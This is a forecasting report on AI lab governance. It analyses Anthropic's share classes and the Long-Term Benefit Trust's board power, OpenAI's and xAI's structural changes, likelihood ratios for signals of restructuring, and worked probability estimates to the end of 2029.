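(The letters mean different things at different labs. OpenAI's Class N stock controls the board, while Anthropic's Class N has no say in it.)

The trust holds a single Class T share, which has no expiry date and does not count in general votes. According to the filing, the directors elected by this share make up a majority of the authorised board, so they should not be outvoted if seats are added for other people. The trust can also remove the directors it elects. But according to Popular AI, the prospectus gives the trust no authority over daily management or strategy, so its influence comes mainly from choosing directors and giving advice.

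Class F is also a single share, held by a company called Founder LLC. It gives Founder LLC control of general shareholder votes, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. New Class A shares do not dilute it. The seven founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each, so in practice they have somewhat more than 50.1% of the votes.

A majority of the founders decides how to vote the share. If they cannot form a majority, its votes are generally split in the same proportions as those of the public's Class A shares. A split among the founders would therefore let ordinary shareholders decide, and this is the main way they could affect the outcome. In *Anthropic goes public*, Vonk (2026) explained to fellow users of Anthropic's products that buyers of the stock otherwise get a claim on profits and a vote that doesn't affect the outcome.

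A founder can leave the LLC by resigning, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause, according to *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a Reuters story republished by Ya Libnan. Lichtenberg reports that founders can keep their voting rights even after giving away 98% of their stock. They have pledged only 80%, so the pledge alone will not end anyone's voting rights.

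Class F disappears once the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. According to Ya Libnan, however, the count includes founders "or their successors". If founders can pass on their places, Class F could outlast all seven of them. Forecasters would need to check how Exhibit 99.2 defines a successor. Unequal voting shares at other companies have typically survived a three-year period, and Class F's automatic ending is weaker than most.

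Class N stock keeps Anthropic's largest business partners out of shareholder votes. After the listing, Amazon held 14.6% of the company's stock and Google 13.4%, not counting the extra shares the banks had an option to buy. If a partner sells its shares to a buyer with no ties to it, the buyer gets Class A stock, which can vote. Zinner points out that suppliers also have rights under their contracts, such as control over when Anthropic can draw on their financing. A company that depends on a few suppliers for chips and money may listen to them even if they can't vote. Zinner found no evidence that any supplier had used its contract to influence Anthropic.

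Class E gives employees a vote without a financial stake. According to Rijo, an employee who joins a rival loses that vote. Popular AI says the votes cover "specified protections". The class has a small role, but it bears directly on who could overrule the trust.

Once Class F has gone, the board will also split into three groups of similar size, each serving three years, according to a Reuters report carried in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* With seven seats, a hostile buyer would need to win at least two annual elections to replace a majority. But while Class T exists, a buyer could never win more than the three seats outside the trust's control, so the staggered terms are mainly a backup in case the trust loses its share.

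### Who could remove or weaken Class T

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders "with the employees" can overrule the trust. A forecaster can use Delaware's rules to test this claim, checking each route to overruling the trust separately.

The founders' 50.1% can carry the general shareholder vote, but it can't pass an ordinary charter amendment by itself. The board has to propose the amendment, and the trust elects four of the seven directors. If the amendment weakened the Class T share, the trust could also block it in the class vote.

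Converting Class T into ordinary stock would not work either under the terms in the September certificate, because the trust had to consent.

A merger is more dangerous, because it can rewrite the charter without that class vote. The founders alone could supply the shareholder majority. But the board must approve a merger first, so the trust's directors could block it if all four of their seats were filled. If one seat were vacant and the chief executive still had his tie-breaking vote, they might not be able to block it. The trust would probably learn of the plan in advance, because it must be notified of a transfer of most of the shares, and it could then fill the vacant seat before the vote.

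The remaining route is the 2023 failsafe, which allows the trust to be changed without the trustees' consent. Such a change leaves the Class T share itself untouched but alters who holds it or how they must use it. Mowshowitz can be right only if the trust agreement or the new charter provides for a vote to make such a change, and if the founders and employees now cast that vote.

Employees have received a class of stock with no right to profits and no general vote, so Anthropic must have wanted their approval for something specific, most likely "protections" of the governance structure. The company also planned for the end of Class T. According to KSL, the filing describes such provisions as a way to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", and the filing would hold directors to the public benefit purpose even if someone outside the mission obtained the Class T share.

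Mowshowitz's one-line conclusion omits the percentages, which matter. If a bare majority of employees is enough, the founders would need to win one staff vote, but if the documents require 85% of Class E, a minority of staff could protect the trust. A forecaster should get the exact vote requirement from the charter that applies after the listing and from Exhibit 99.1, and check that the two agree.

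If Anthropic had kept an old override threshold, the founders' new share of the vote would have made it a much weaker protection. Suppose the override still took 85% of all general votes, including Class F. The founders would start with 50.1%, so they would need another 34.9 points from Class A, whose holders have 49.9 points in total. That is 70% of the Class A votes. At the earlier 75% threshold, they would need only half. Before the listing, when Class F didn't exist, the founders had to win over far more of the other shareholders.

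If Mowshowitz is right, the founders needed venture investors to agree to override the trust in 2025, but would now need their own employees to agree. That would reduce the risk that shareholders remove the trust to raise profits. It would do less to protect the trust in a dispute with the founders, because the employees work for them.

### Whether the listing preserved the original structure

The case that Anthropic kept its original governance structure rests on the board. The trust still elects four of seven directors, with no end date, and Anthropic is still a public benefit corporation. Zinner concluded that the listing added to the founders' power "without replacing the trust's board majority". The trust's position improved in one way, because preferred investors lost their separate right to elect a director. The founders' votes may also protect the trust, since a hostile buyer could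 acquire every Class A share and still lose every general vote.

The opposite case is that the listing gave the founders more power. Before it, they had no extra votes and needed other shareholders' support for almost everything. Now they can decide general votes alone and fill three board seats. Mowshowitz expects them to run Anthropic "indefinitely", with the trust taking over only once enough of them have left. On this view, the trust is now a backup rather than the company's main safeguard, as it was before.

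Two details support the sceptics. Because the trust controls the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from needing an independent nominating committee. Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president, on that committee, according to KSL. The committee also gets advance notice when the trustees choose a new trustee, which lets a senior manager comment on, but not veto, the choice of who will oversee her.

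The lawyers' 2023 account described the trustees as a group of "experts in AI and ethics", but the trustees in October 2026 were experts in global health, national security, economics and physics. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, which fairly describes their careers. Their expertise matters more for what the trust does with its power than for whether it keeps it. Bernanke, for instance, has more experience of resisting political pressure than most AI researchers.

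Whether Anthropic has kept its original structure depends partly on which structure counts as the original. In 2021 it was a public benefit corporation with no trust, so founder control is partly a return to that arrangement. Compared with the 2023 design, the listing changed who owns the company and who wins general votes, but not who elects most of the board. Board elections matter most for a forecast about control, because directors hire the chief executive and must approve any amendment or merger. The case for preservation is therefore stronger, as long as the founders and the trust avoid a serious dispute. In such a dispute, the new votes would help the founders, and the override would matter a great deal.

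In Zinner's diagram of the voting structure, one of the trust's four seats needs an additional approval. If that approval belongs to someone outside the trust, the trust can fill only three of the seven seats on its own. The question template given earlier requires that a body can fill a majority "without anyone else's consent". Applied strictly, it might count the trust as having lost its power on the question's first day. A better question is whether the trust loses the right to elect four directors on the terms that applied when the company listed.

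### A checklist for any charter

The same steps work for other labs, including private ones whose charters are on file with a state.

1. Get every version of the charter, with dates. Compare the clauses on directors, share classes and amendments. If the company is about to list, read the charter that will apply afterwards.
2. Write down each board seat, who fills it, who can remove that director and whether anyone else must approve the choice. Mark the empty seats.
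3. Check how the board decides. Look for tie-breaking votes and for matters that need more than a simple majority, and work out how many directors each percentage means.
4. Find the clause that protects the special share. Note who votes on changing it, which shares count towards the total and whether the threshold changes over time.
5. Try to get round that clause. Go through a merger, a conversion, a sale of the business, the issue of new shares and a larger board, and see whether the same people can block each one.
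6. List the agreements the charter mentions, such as trust, voting and investor agreements. If one is secret, treat its contents as unknown, and do not assume that it is harmless.
7. Look up the defined terms. "Founder", "cause", "successor" and "funds raised" may all have narrower or wider meanings than in ordinary English.
8. Find everything that ends a right automatically, whether a date, a departure, a sale of shares or a fall below some percentage. Then read what replaces it.
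9. Find out who chooses the people behind a controlling body, how long they serve and who can take them to court.
10. Put a name next to every veto, and ask whether that person or group would have a reason to use it. A veto held by someone who would gain from the change is worth little.

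## Which signals should move the forecast, and by how much

A forecaster can learn from a charter who would have to agree to a change, but not whether anyone is preparing one. The best public evidence that a company is preparing a change is a plan it has published or papers it has filed for a stock market listing. Resignations and reworded mission statements attract a lot of attention but should barely move a forecast.

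The likelihood ratios below are judgements. Fourteen changes at fourteen labs are too few to measure them, and some rest on one case or none. Each applies to a change within a year of the signal, in the dimension named beside it, so the forecaster should start from the yearly base rate for that dimension. The labs' own record gives these:

- 18% for any structural change (14 in 71.4 lab-years)
- 6.8% for a listing (3 in 42.5 lab-years, counting from 2023)
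- 4.1% for a change of legal form or profit caps (3 in 71.4 lab-years)
- 3.4% for the original controller losing the board (2 in 58.5 lab-years)

### Signals that a change is coming

| Signal | Where to look | Notice it gave | Cases with no such change | Dimension | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company publishes a plan | Company website | 10 months (OpenAI) | OpenAI's plan to end nonprofit control | The one in the plan | 100 |
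| Confidential listing papers | Company announcement | 5½ months (Anthropic) | OpenAI, so far | Ownership | 40 |
| Press report of a plan | Financial press | 3 months (Anthropic), 13 months (OpenAI) | OpenAI's plan to end nonprofit control | The one in the report | 15 |
| Funding conditional on restructuring | Press reports of investment terms | About a year (OpenAI) | None known | Legal form, profits | 15 |
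| Capital needs the present form cannot meet | Company statements, debts | Varies | Common | Any | 3 |
| Charter amendment affecting a special share | State registry | 2 months (Anthropic) | Anthropic's trust kept its majority | Board | 3 |
| Most of a controlling body leaves at once | Company announcement | Nearly 2 years (OpenAI) | None in the following year | Board | 2 |
| Move of legal home | State registries | No case | No case | Board | 2 |
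| One founder or director leaves | News, company website | About a year (OpenAI, 2019) | Common | Board | 1.2 |
| Vacant seat on a controlling body | Company website | 6 months (Anthropic) | Anthropic, 2024 and 2026 | Board | 1.2 |
| Edited mission statement | Tax returns, websites | Varies | Most years at OpenAI | Mission, legal form | 1.1 |
| Public promise not to change | Company statements | None | Some kept, some broken | The one promised | 0.9 |

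The ratio for conditional funding is based on little data. Of the three changes to legal form or profit caps, one (OpenAI's in 2025) followed conditional funding. The other 68 or so lab-years contain no known case, which would make the ratio infinite. A standard correction adds half a case to each count and one to each total, giving (1.5 / 4) / (0.5 / 69), or 52. But investment terms are usually secret, and a single undiscovered condition at a lab that didn't change would cut the ratio to 17, so 15 is a safer estimate.

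Nearly every lab needs more money, so a need for capital is a weak signal unless the lab's structure prevents it from raising the money. In December 2024, OpenAI had just raised $6.6 billion in what was then the largest venture round in history, yet it wrote that investors needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness", as Fortune (2024) reported. Seven of the fourteen changes followed a shortage of money that the lab could not easily fix under its existing structure. If one in six ordinary lab-years has such a shortage, which is a guess, the likelihood ratio is 3.

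This signal is absent at Anthropic today, despite its enormous need for money, because it can sell more ordinary shares without affecting the trust's share. Mowshowitz found about $131 billion in cash and roughly $800 billion of computing commitments in its listing papers, and Zinner reports that it expects to keep about $117 billion from the share sales in November. That leaves about $550 billion for revenue and new funding to cover.

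Press reports have a mixed record. Reporters correctly described the end of OpenAI's profit caps and the extra votes for Anthropic's founders. They also reported that OpenAI's nonprofit would lose control, which OpenAI did intend at the time. Reuters' *OpenAI outlines new for-profit structure in bid to stay ahead* (2024) could treat the December announcement as confirmation of its September story. A likelihood ratio of 15 for a press report raises a 4.1% base rate to 39%, and a ratio of 100 for the company's own published plan raises it to 81%.

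Of the four labs that have filed listing papers, three (Anthropic, Zhipu and MiniMax) listed within a year. This fits a likelihood ratio of 40, which raises the 6.8% base rate to about 75%. Cautious language around a filing doesn't help predict whether the lab will list. Anthropic said its offering would depend on market conditions, and OpenAI said it had made no final decision on timing, according to *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026). Anthropic listed less than six months later, while OpenAI postponed. Listing papers should barely change the forecast of who appoints the board (a ratio near 1), because no lab's controller has yet lost the board in a listing.

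Private companies amend their charters at almost every funding round, so a routine amendment has a likelihood ratio of about 1. An amendment that affects a special share deserves a closer look, though it may strengthen the controlling body, as one did when Anthropic created the trust's Class T stock at the close of its Series C round.

No lab in the count clearly moved its legal home before changing its governance structure, so the ratio of 2 is based only on the reasoning that a charity could weaken its regulator's power over it by moving. The ratio should be higher for OpenAI, perhaps 5, because the California Department of Justice obtained a commitment that the company would stay in the state. Breaking that commitment would have serious consequences, so OpenAI would be unlikely to do it without a reason.

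Departures are common and usually don't change a lab's governance structure. Safe Superintelligence lost one of its three founders and Thinking Machines lost a third of its team, and neither has changed form. Replacing most of a board at once is more serious, but OpenAI's new directors took 13 months to publish a plan, so a one-year ratio understates the effect. Judging by those at the Long-Term Benefit Trust, vacancies are poor predictors of structural change.

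Mission edits are weak evidence of a coming structural change because they are so common. OpenAI reworded the mission on its tax return six times in nine years. If edits occur in two-thirds of ordinary years, then even if one preceded every structural change, the likelihood ratio would be only 1 / 0.67, or 1.5.

How much weight a promise deserves depends on who can enforce it. Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, but Ortutay points out that it was not legally binding. OpenAI dropped its promise to return most of its profits to the world, but it kept its 2025 promise of nonprofit control, and the nonprofit received a stake worth more than the $100 billion OpenAI had announced before the recapitalisation. By then, two attorneys general were negotiating the terms. A promise that a regulator can enforce in court deserves a ratio of about 0.5.

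### Signals that a plan will stall or shrink

Once a plan exists, these ratios apply to the part of it that opponents object to. For OpenAI, that part was the nonprofit's power over the board.

| Signal | Where to look | Notice it gave at OpenAI | What still went ahead | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney general's inquiry | State press releases, letters to courts | 7 months before the retreat | New legal form, end of profit caps | 0.3 |
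| Lawsuit survives a motion to dismiss | Court records | Days | The whole recapitalisation | 0.8 |
| Organised staff or civic opposition | Open letters, petitions | 2 weeks to 5 months | New legal form, end of profit caps | 0.7 alone, 0.9 after an inquiry |
| Ballot measure proposed | Secretary of State | None, filed after the change | Everything | 1 |

Hospital takeover rates from Lewellen and colleagues are an outside check on the first ratio. The rates for nonprofits work out to roughly 3.7% a year in states where officials had no approval power and 1.1% where they did, a ratio of 0.3. The comparison isn't exact, because the hospital ratio measures the effect of having an approval power, while an inquiry is a sign that officials may use one.

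An official's power to go to court over the specific thing the plan would change matters more than the inquiry. The UK's competition regulator examined Microsoft's deal with Inflection and cleared it. A forecaster should use 0.3 only when the official has that power, and something near 1 otherwise.

An inquiry can also be evidence that a plan exists. California's attorney general said in October 2025 that his office had been investigating OpenAI's restructuring for a year and a half. That puts the start around April 2024, months before Reuters reported the plan. An outsider who learned of the inquiry before any plan was public should have thought some change at OpenAI more likely, but thought it less likely that the nonprofit would lose control of the board if a plan did appear.

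Musk's lawsuit was probably less effective than it looks. Cheddar's *OpenAI reverses course* reports that a federal judge dismissed some of his claims and sent others to trial in the week before OpenAI's retreat. But the trial was a year away, and the recapitalisation closed before it began. The jury then rejected the $150 billion suit, according to Tabios (2026), *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. A suit is a real obstacle when a judge may rule before the deal closes. A court order halting the deal would justify a ratio of 0.1 or lower.

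Another petition adds little once the forecaster has counted the attorneys general and their inquiry, because civic opposition worked mainly through them. Not For Private Gain addressed its open letter to the attorneys general. The critics also had some direct effect, since OpenAI told California that it had increased its contact with nonprofits and created a commission to advise its leaders.

Staff opposition could matter more at Anthropic, where employees hold a special class of voting stock. If Mowshowitz is right that the founders need the employees to overrule the trust, an organised refusal by staff would block that route. The ratio for overruling the trust might then be 0.2 or less, depending on the percentage the documents require.

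### What became of the California ballot measure

The California Charitable Assets Protection Act failed in August 2026 because its backers did not collect enough signatures. Poornima Ramarao, whose son had worked at OpenAI and died in 2024, filed it on 1 December 2025 with the support of the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity. OpenAI had completed its recapitalisation five weeks before the filing, so the backers were trying to undo or supervise a change that had already happened.

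The initiative's first version covered research nonprofits with more than $1 billion in assets and would have created a state board able to reverse conversions made since the start of 2024, according to Ballotpedia's *California Oversight of Nonprofit Scientific and Technological Research Organizations Initiative (2026)*. The backers then amended it. The official summary, published by the California Secretary of State, describes a seven-member Charitable Trust Oversight Board and does not mention reversing conversions. Nonprofits like OpenAI's would have had to appoint independent directors, and labs under the board's supervision would have needed its approval before materially expanding what their AI could do.

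The campaign needed 546,651 signatures by 13 August. The next day, *Initiative* (Hackeling, 2026), a notice to county election officials, declared that the petition had failed. The Secretary of State recorded the date when another failed measure reached a quarter of the signatures it needed, but there is no such date for this one, so it may never have got that far. A campaign that used the full period would also have missed the November ballot, because the deadline for verifying signatures was 25 June.

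The problem was probably money. Ballotpedia put the average cost of a required signature in California in 2024 at $15.08, which comes to about $8.2 million for this measure. The campaign's website published an open letter asking Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and other rich people to pay for it.

Forecasters on Good Judgment Open gave the measure a 23% chance of getting enough signatures. It fell short, which gives their forecast a respectable Brier score of 0.05. Two measures on AI and child safety also ran out of time that summer. For future measures, the useful signals are a large donation or a report that the campaign has reached a quarter of its signatures. Filing a measure costs little, so it should not move the forecast.

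### OpenAI's abandoned plan as a false alarm

OpenAI's December 2024 plan is a good test of these ratios because one part failed and the rest went ahead. OpenAI (2024) published the plan in *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission*, after Delaware's inquiry had become public.

The base rate for the nonprofit losing control of the board is 3.4%, or odds of 0.035. The published plan multiplies those odds by 100, raising them to 3.5, a probability of 78%. The attorney general's inquiry then multiplies them by 0.3, lowering them to 1.05, or 51%. The Metaculus community's forecast on a similar question that month was 90%. The nonprofit kept control, so a forecast of 51% would have had a Brier score of 0.26, compared with 0.81 for 90% (lower is better).

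The same plan raises the chance of a new legal form or an end to the profit caps from 4.1% to 81%. The inquiry does not change that figure, since the attorneys general had no strong reason to oppose either change. When OpenAI revised the plan in May 2025, it kept every step except the loss of nonprofit control (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

This test favors the ratios because they were chosen after the outcome was known. The hospital data provide some independent support for the 0.3, but nothing comparable supports the 100. If that ratio were 300 instead, which would mean that companies nearly always carry out what they publish, the forecast for the board would have been 76% even with the inquiry.

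After OpenAI scaled back its restructuring plan, the main uncertainty was whether investors would still fund the company. Altman said the new plan worked "well enough for investors that they're happy to continue to fund us", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge*, but he had an obvious interest in saying so. The non-binding agreement with Microsoft that OpenAI announced later was better evidence, because Microsoft could have blocked the restructuring.

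### xAI's unannounced change

xAI gave up its public benefit status in May 2024 with almost no warning. The Decoder had explained that Nevada law required the company to have an outsider assess its social impact every year and to publish a report. xAI never delivered one, according to MediaPost. But the company was only 14 months old when it dropped the status, so at most one report could have been late. Even a generous ratio of 3 for a missing report would have taken a 1.7% base rate to 5%.

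Public statements were misleading in xAI's case. In May 2025, a year after xAI stopped being a public benefit corporation, Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff still described it as one. The only reliable way to learn of the change was to look up the company's records in Nevada.

Outsiders seem to get more notice when more people must agree to a change. OpenAI needed agreement from two attorneys general, Microsoft and its investors, and outsiders had 13 months' warning from the press. Anthropic needed a shareholder vote, and the details leaked about eight weeks before the listing. Musk could change xAI more or less alone. For a lab with a single controller, a lack of news is therefore weak evidence that nothing is happening, and the forecast should stay close to the base rate.

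Early planning can also stay private for years. OpenAI's founders were negotiating over its structure in 2017, two years before the capped-profit company existed. OpenAI has since published evidence about those talks, including a court filing that quotes Greg Brockman's private diary, which no forecaster could have read at the time.

### Signals that share a cause

Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if each signal adds information the others did not. In August 2026 The Information reported that Anthropic's founders would get extra votes. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* noted that Bloomberg had reported the same thing, and Deccan Chronicle ran a Reuters summary. Treating these as three signals with a ratio of 15 each would multiply the odds by 3,375. The Reuters summary added no evidence, because it relied on The Information.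 Bloomberg may have had its own sources, which could justify raising the combined ratio from 15 to 20.

A funding round and a press report about the lab's plans are harder to separate. Suppose a lab takes money on condition that it restructures, and a newspaper then reports a plan to restructure. Each signal has a likelihood ratio of 15 on its own. Applying both ratios raises a 4.1% base rate to 91%, while applying only one raises it to 39%.

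The second signal's ratio should compare how likely that signal is with and without a change, given that the first signal has already appeared. Once conditional funding has been offered, journalists will probably hear about a plan whether or not it succeeds. If they report one in 90% of cases where a change follows and in 60% where none does, the report's ratio is 0.9 / 0.6, or 1.5. The combined ratio is then 15 × 1.5 = 22.5, and the forecast is 49%. The 90% and 60% are invented, but almost any plausible pair gives a result much nearer 39% than 91%.

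The same problem affects signals against a change. The Delaware Department of Justice said it began its review "in reaction to news" of OpenAI's plan, and the charities then petitioned officials who were already reviewing it. Multiplying the separate ratios for the inquiry (0.3), the lawsuit (0.8) and the opposition (0.7) gives 0.17. Using 0.9 for the opposition gives 0.22, and a cautious forecaster would stay nearer 0.3.

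It helps to write down what caused each signal before assigning any numbers. Signals that share a cause belong in one group. The strongest signal in the group gets its full ratio, and the others together rarely justify a further factor above 1.5, or below 0.7 if they count against the change.

### How much an error in a ratio matters

Another forecaster could reasonably halve or double any of these ratios. The effect depends on where the forecast stands:

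| Forecast for the next year | Before the signal | Ratio halved | Ratio as given | Ratio doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lab lists after filing confidential papers (40) | 7% | 59% | 75% | 85% |
| A change of legal form follows a press report (15) | 4% | 24% | 39% | 56% |
| OpenAI's plan to end nonprofit control survives an inquiry (0.3) | 78% | 34% | 51% | 68% |
| A controller loses the board after a seat falls vacant (1.2) | 3% | 2% | 4% | 8% |

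Doubling or halving one likelihood ratio moves a probability by at most about 17 percentage points, with the largest shifts near 50%. For a rare event, the shift is only a few points or less, but it nearly doubles or halves the probability, which matters to anyone pricing a bet on the event or insuring against it.

Errors in the same direction have a larger combined effect. If both ratios in the OpenAI example are half their correct values, the forecast for the end of nonprofit control should have been 81% instead of 51%. If both are double their correct values, it should have been 21%. A forecaster who combines several of these ratios should therefore give a range.

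For a longer forecast, the ratio should affect only the first year unless the signal sets a later deadline. A press report raises the first-year chance of a new legal form to 39%. If the chance in each of the next two years is the ordinary 4.1%, the three-year chance is 1 − 0.61 × 0.96 × 0.96, or 44%, compared with 12% before the report. If nothing has happened by the end of the first year, the report has lost most of its value and the forecast should fall back towards the base rate.

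## Worked forecasts to the end of 2029

The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust will probably both keep their power over their companies' boards through the end of 2029. A small private lab such as Thinking Machines is much more likely to change hands.

| Event by 31 December 2029 | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| The OpenAI Foundation loses its sole power to appoint the company's board | 6% | 1–14% |
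| Anthropic's trust loses its power to elect a board majority | 8% | 4–18% |
| OpenAI or Anthropic stops being a public benefit corporation (PBC) | 5% | 3–16% |
| Another company buys Thinking Machines or empties it through a licence-and-hire deal | 27% | 11–49% |

These are the author's estimates as of 5 December 2026. The ranges come from repeating each calculation with higher and lower inputs, so they are not confidence intervals.

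### Shared rules and inputs

The same rules apply to all four questions:

> The question covers 5 December 2026 to 31 December 2029. It uses the rules on legal effect, successor companies and evidence from the template in "Wording the question, and how earlier forecasts fared", except that the successor rule does not apply to Thinking Machines. A panel of three people named in advance will settle any dispute.

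The rule on successors is worth settling early. Good Judgment Open promised only "further instructions" if a successor replaced OpenAI, which leaves forecasters guessing how the question would treat the kind of event they are trying to predict.

The base rates come from earlier sections:

| Event | Rate per year | Section that derives it |
|---|---|---|
| A lab's original controller loses the board | 3.4% | Counting how often AI labs have changed their structure |
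| Same, with Inflection and Adept as losses | 6.8% | Counting how often AI labs have changed their structure |
| A US nonprofit or public hospital becomes for-profit | 0.4–0.8% | Base rates from nonprofits and mutuals that became ordinary companies |
| One of the largest UK building societies converts | 5.7% | Base rates from nonprofits and mutuals that became ordinary companies |
| A Danish foundation-owned company ends | 2–5% | Base rates from companies built to limit shareholder power |
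| A PBC drops its status | 1.7% | Base rates from companies built to limit shareholder power |
| A dual-class company merges into another | 4.0% | Base rates from companies built to limit shareholder power |

Each forecast starts with a weighted average of the relevant rates. A consent factor then adjusts it for who could block the change. The factor is 1 when nobody independent has a veto, and 0.3 when an outsider has one and would want to use it. The 0.3 comes from the record of hospital takeovers.

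The forecasts apply the likelihood ratios from "Which signals should move the forecast, and by how much" only to the first year. They also include a ratio for when no plan has been reported. If journalists usually learn of a plan four months before it takes effect, they would already have reported a third of the changes due in the next year, so the ratio for no report would be 0.67. Journalists miss some plans, so the forecasts use 0.8.

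The period lasts 3.07 years, so the formula is

probability = 1 − exp(−adjusted rate × (first-year ratio + 2.07))

Multiplying a rate by a likelihood ratio gives nearly the same result as multiplying odds when the probabilities are small.

| Step | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's trust | PBC status, each company | Thinking Machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted base rate per year | 1.72% | 4.1% | 1.7% | 10.2% |
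| Consent factor | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Adjusted rate | 1.20% | 2.46% | 0.85% | 10.2% |
| First-year ratio | 1.04 | 0.96 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Probability from the formula | 3.7% | 7.2% | 2.4% | 28% |
| Other routes | Listing 2%, government 0.5% | Government 0.5% | Merger 0.5% | Closure, −1 point |
| Result | 6% | 8% | 2.9%, or 5% for either | 27% |

### The OpenAI Foundation's power over the board

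> Will the OpenAI Foundation lose its sole power to appoint the directors of OpenAI Group PBC? The answer is yes if anyone else gains the right to appoint or elect even one director, or if the Foundation starts to need someone else's consent to fill a seat. Shareholders' existing power to remove directors does not count. Neither do empty seats, overlapping boards or a court monitor who has no say in appointments.

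The word "sole" makes a yes more likely than if the question asked about a majority. If OpenAI gave its new public shareholders one of ten board seats, the Foundation would still control the board, but the question would resolve yes.

The base rate is an average weighted 40% to hospitals (0.6% a year, the middle of the two studies), 40% to Danish foundation-owned companies (2%, the lower end) and 20% to the labs' own record (3.4%), which comes to 0.24 + 0.80 + 0.68 = 1.72% a year. The labs' record is included because no hospital ever had investors with this much money at stake.

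A consent factor of 0.7 is more reasonable than 0.3, because the hospital rate already reflects officials' vetoes and the Foundation's own directors could choose to give up its power. Two attorneys general could go to court to defend that power, which would otherwise justify a low factor.

The main new signal is OpenAI's difficulty in raising money. In September it wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By December it had cut this to at most $20 billion at $1.25 trillion because too few investors were interested, according to EconoTimes. It had raised about $11 billion of that, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026). A need for capital that the present structure cannot meet would have a ratio of 3, but the reduced valuation is still 47% above March's, and OpenAI's losses and high asking price explain the shortfall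 at least as well as its governance does. The shortfall therefore gets a ratio of 1.3, which gives 1.04 when multiplied by the 0.8 for silence.

The base rates do not cover a poor reception for OpenAI's listing. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor who has studied companies with "mission guardians" (people who can overrule investors to protect a purpose), thinks this could reopen the 2025 settlement. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, quotes him as saying it "wouldn't surprise" him if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement. A rough estimate of this route multiplies four guesses:

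- a 20% chance that investors blame the structure for a low price
- a 50% chance that OpenAI then asks for changes
- a 40% chance that the request covers board appointments
- a 50% chance that the attorneys general agree

The product is 2%. Adding 0.5% for a government takeover gives 1 − 0.963 × 0.98 × 0.995, or 6%.

Fried also argues that the Foundation's directors are no more constrained than the nonprofit's were in 2023, so investors have reason to want them gone. This is a good argument about the next few decades, but it matters less before 2030. Investors have little reason to fight a controller that agrees with management, and nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Fried himself doubts they will "do anything crazy" soon.

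The low end of the range uses only the lower hospital rate, 0.4%. The high end uses the labs' rate of 3.4% with no consent discount and doubles the figures for the two extra routes.

### The trust's majority at Anthropic

> Will Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust lose its power to elect a majority of the company's directors? The answer is yes if the trust can no longer elect and remove a majority of directors (at least four on a board of seven) on the terms that applied when the company listed. It is also yes if a new contract or a change to the trust agreement lets someone outside the trust choose its trustees or direct their votes. Empty seats and new trustees chosen by the existing ones do not count as a loss of power.

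The rule about contracts matters because an opponent could take over the trust without changing its special share. As loops noticed, the trust was already party to an unpublished voting agreement, which might have limited its choice of directors. The question therefore counts only restrictions added after listing.

The base rate is 4.1%, the average of the labs' own record (3.4%) and the upper end for Danish foundations (4.8% before rounding). The trust can block an ordinary charter amendment, and its directors can block a merger. But there is probably an override that doesn't need the trustees' consent, so the consent factor is 0.6, about halfway between the values for a firm veto and no veto.

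If Mowshowitz is right that the founders need the employees to overrule the trust, the forecast depends heavily on how many employees would have to agree. If the threshold were 85%, a factor of 0.4 would be more appropriate and the forecast would fall to 5%. If a bare majority were enough, removing the trust would be easier than at a typical lab, and a factor of 1.5 would give 18%, the top of the range. Reading the exhibits to the listing papers is therefore the easiest way to improve the forecast.

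Gioino also reports Fried's view, from before the listing, that investors are less likely to use the override because trustees who know they can be dismissed will back down before a dispute goes that far. If he is right, the trust could keep its formal power until 2030 by rarely using it, and a "no" on this question would be weak evidence about the trust's influence.

No published plan or press report suggests that anyone wants to remove the trust, so the ratio for silence is 0.8. The empty trustee position has a ratio of 1.2. Money is not currently a reason to remove the trust, because Zinner puts the commitments due in the year from 30 September at about $70.7 billion, less than Anthropic raised in November.

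The low end of the range uses the lower Danish rate, 2%, with the same consent factor.

### Which choice matters most

The trust forecast can be repeated with other reference classes and with a broader definition of change:

| Version of the trust forecast | Result |
|---|---|
| As above | 8% |
| Base rate from the largest UK building societies (5.7%) | 10% |
| Base rate from US hospitals (0.6%) | 2% |
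| Any structural change at Anthropic | 46% |
| Any structural change, leaving xAI out of the base rate | 36% |

The two broader versions use the labs' record since 2023, excluding listings because Anthropic has already listed. That leaves nine changes in 42.5 lab-years, or 21% a year. These versions include no consent discount because many changes of this kind harm nobody who has a veto.

Changing the definition of "change" multiplies the forecast by about six, while changing the reference class moves it by only a few points. Two people who put the chance of change at Anthropic at 8% and 46% may disagree only about what counts as "change", so it is best to compare definitions before arguing about reference classes such as hospitals and building societies.

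The choice of reference class still matters when pricing a bet, because 10% is five times 2%. The hospital rate is probably too low for Anthropic, since no attorney general has the role at Anthropic that two have at OpenAI.

### Public benefit status

> Will OpenAI Group PBC or Anthropic, PBC stop being a public benefit corporation? The answer is yes if either company's charter no longer gives it that status, unless the company has moved to another state and taken an equivalent status there. Rewording the public benefit does not count.

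The 1.7% is based on a single case, xAI. One man controlled that company, while Anthropic and OpenAI would each need the consent of a board chosen by a body that exists to protect the mission. That difference justifies a consent factor of 0.5. The formula gives 2.4% for each company, and the chance of a merger into a company that isn't a PBC adds 0.5 percentage points.

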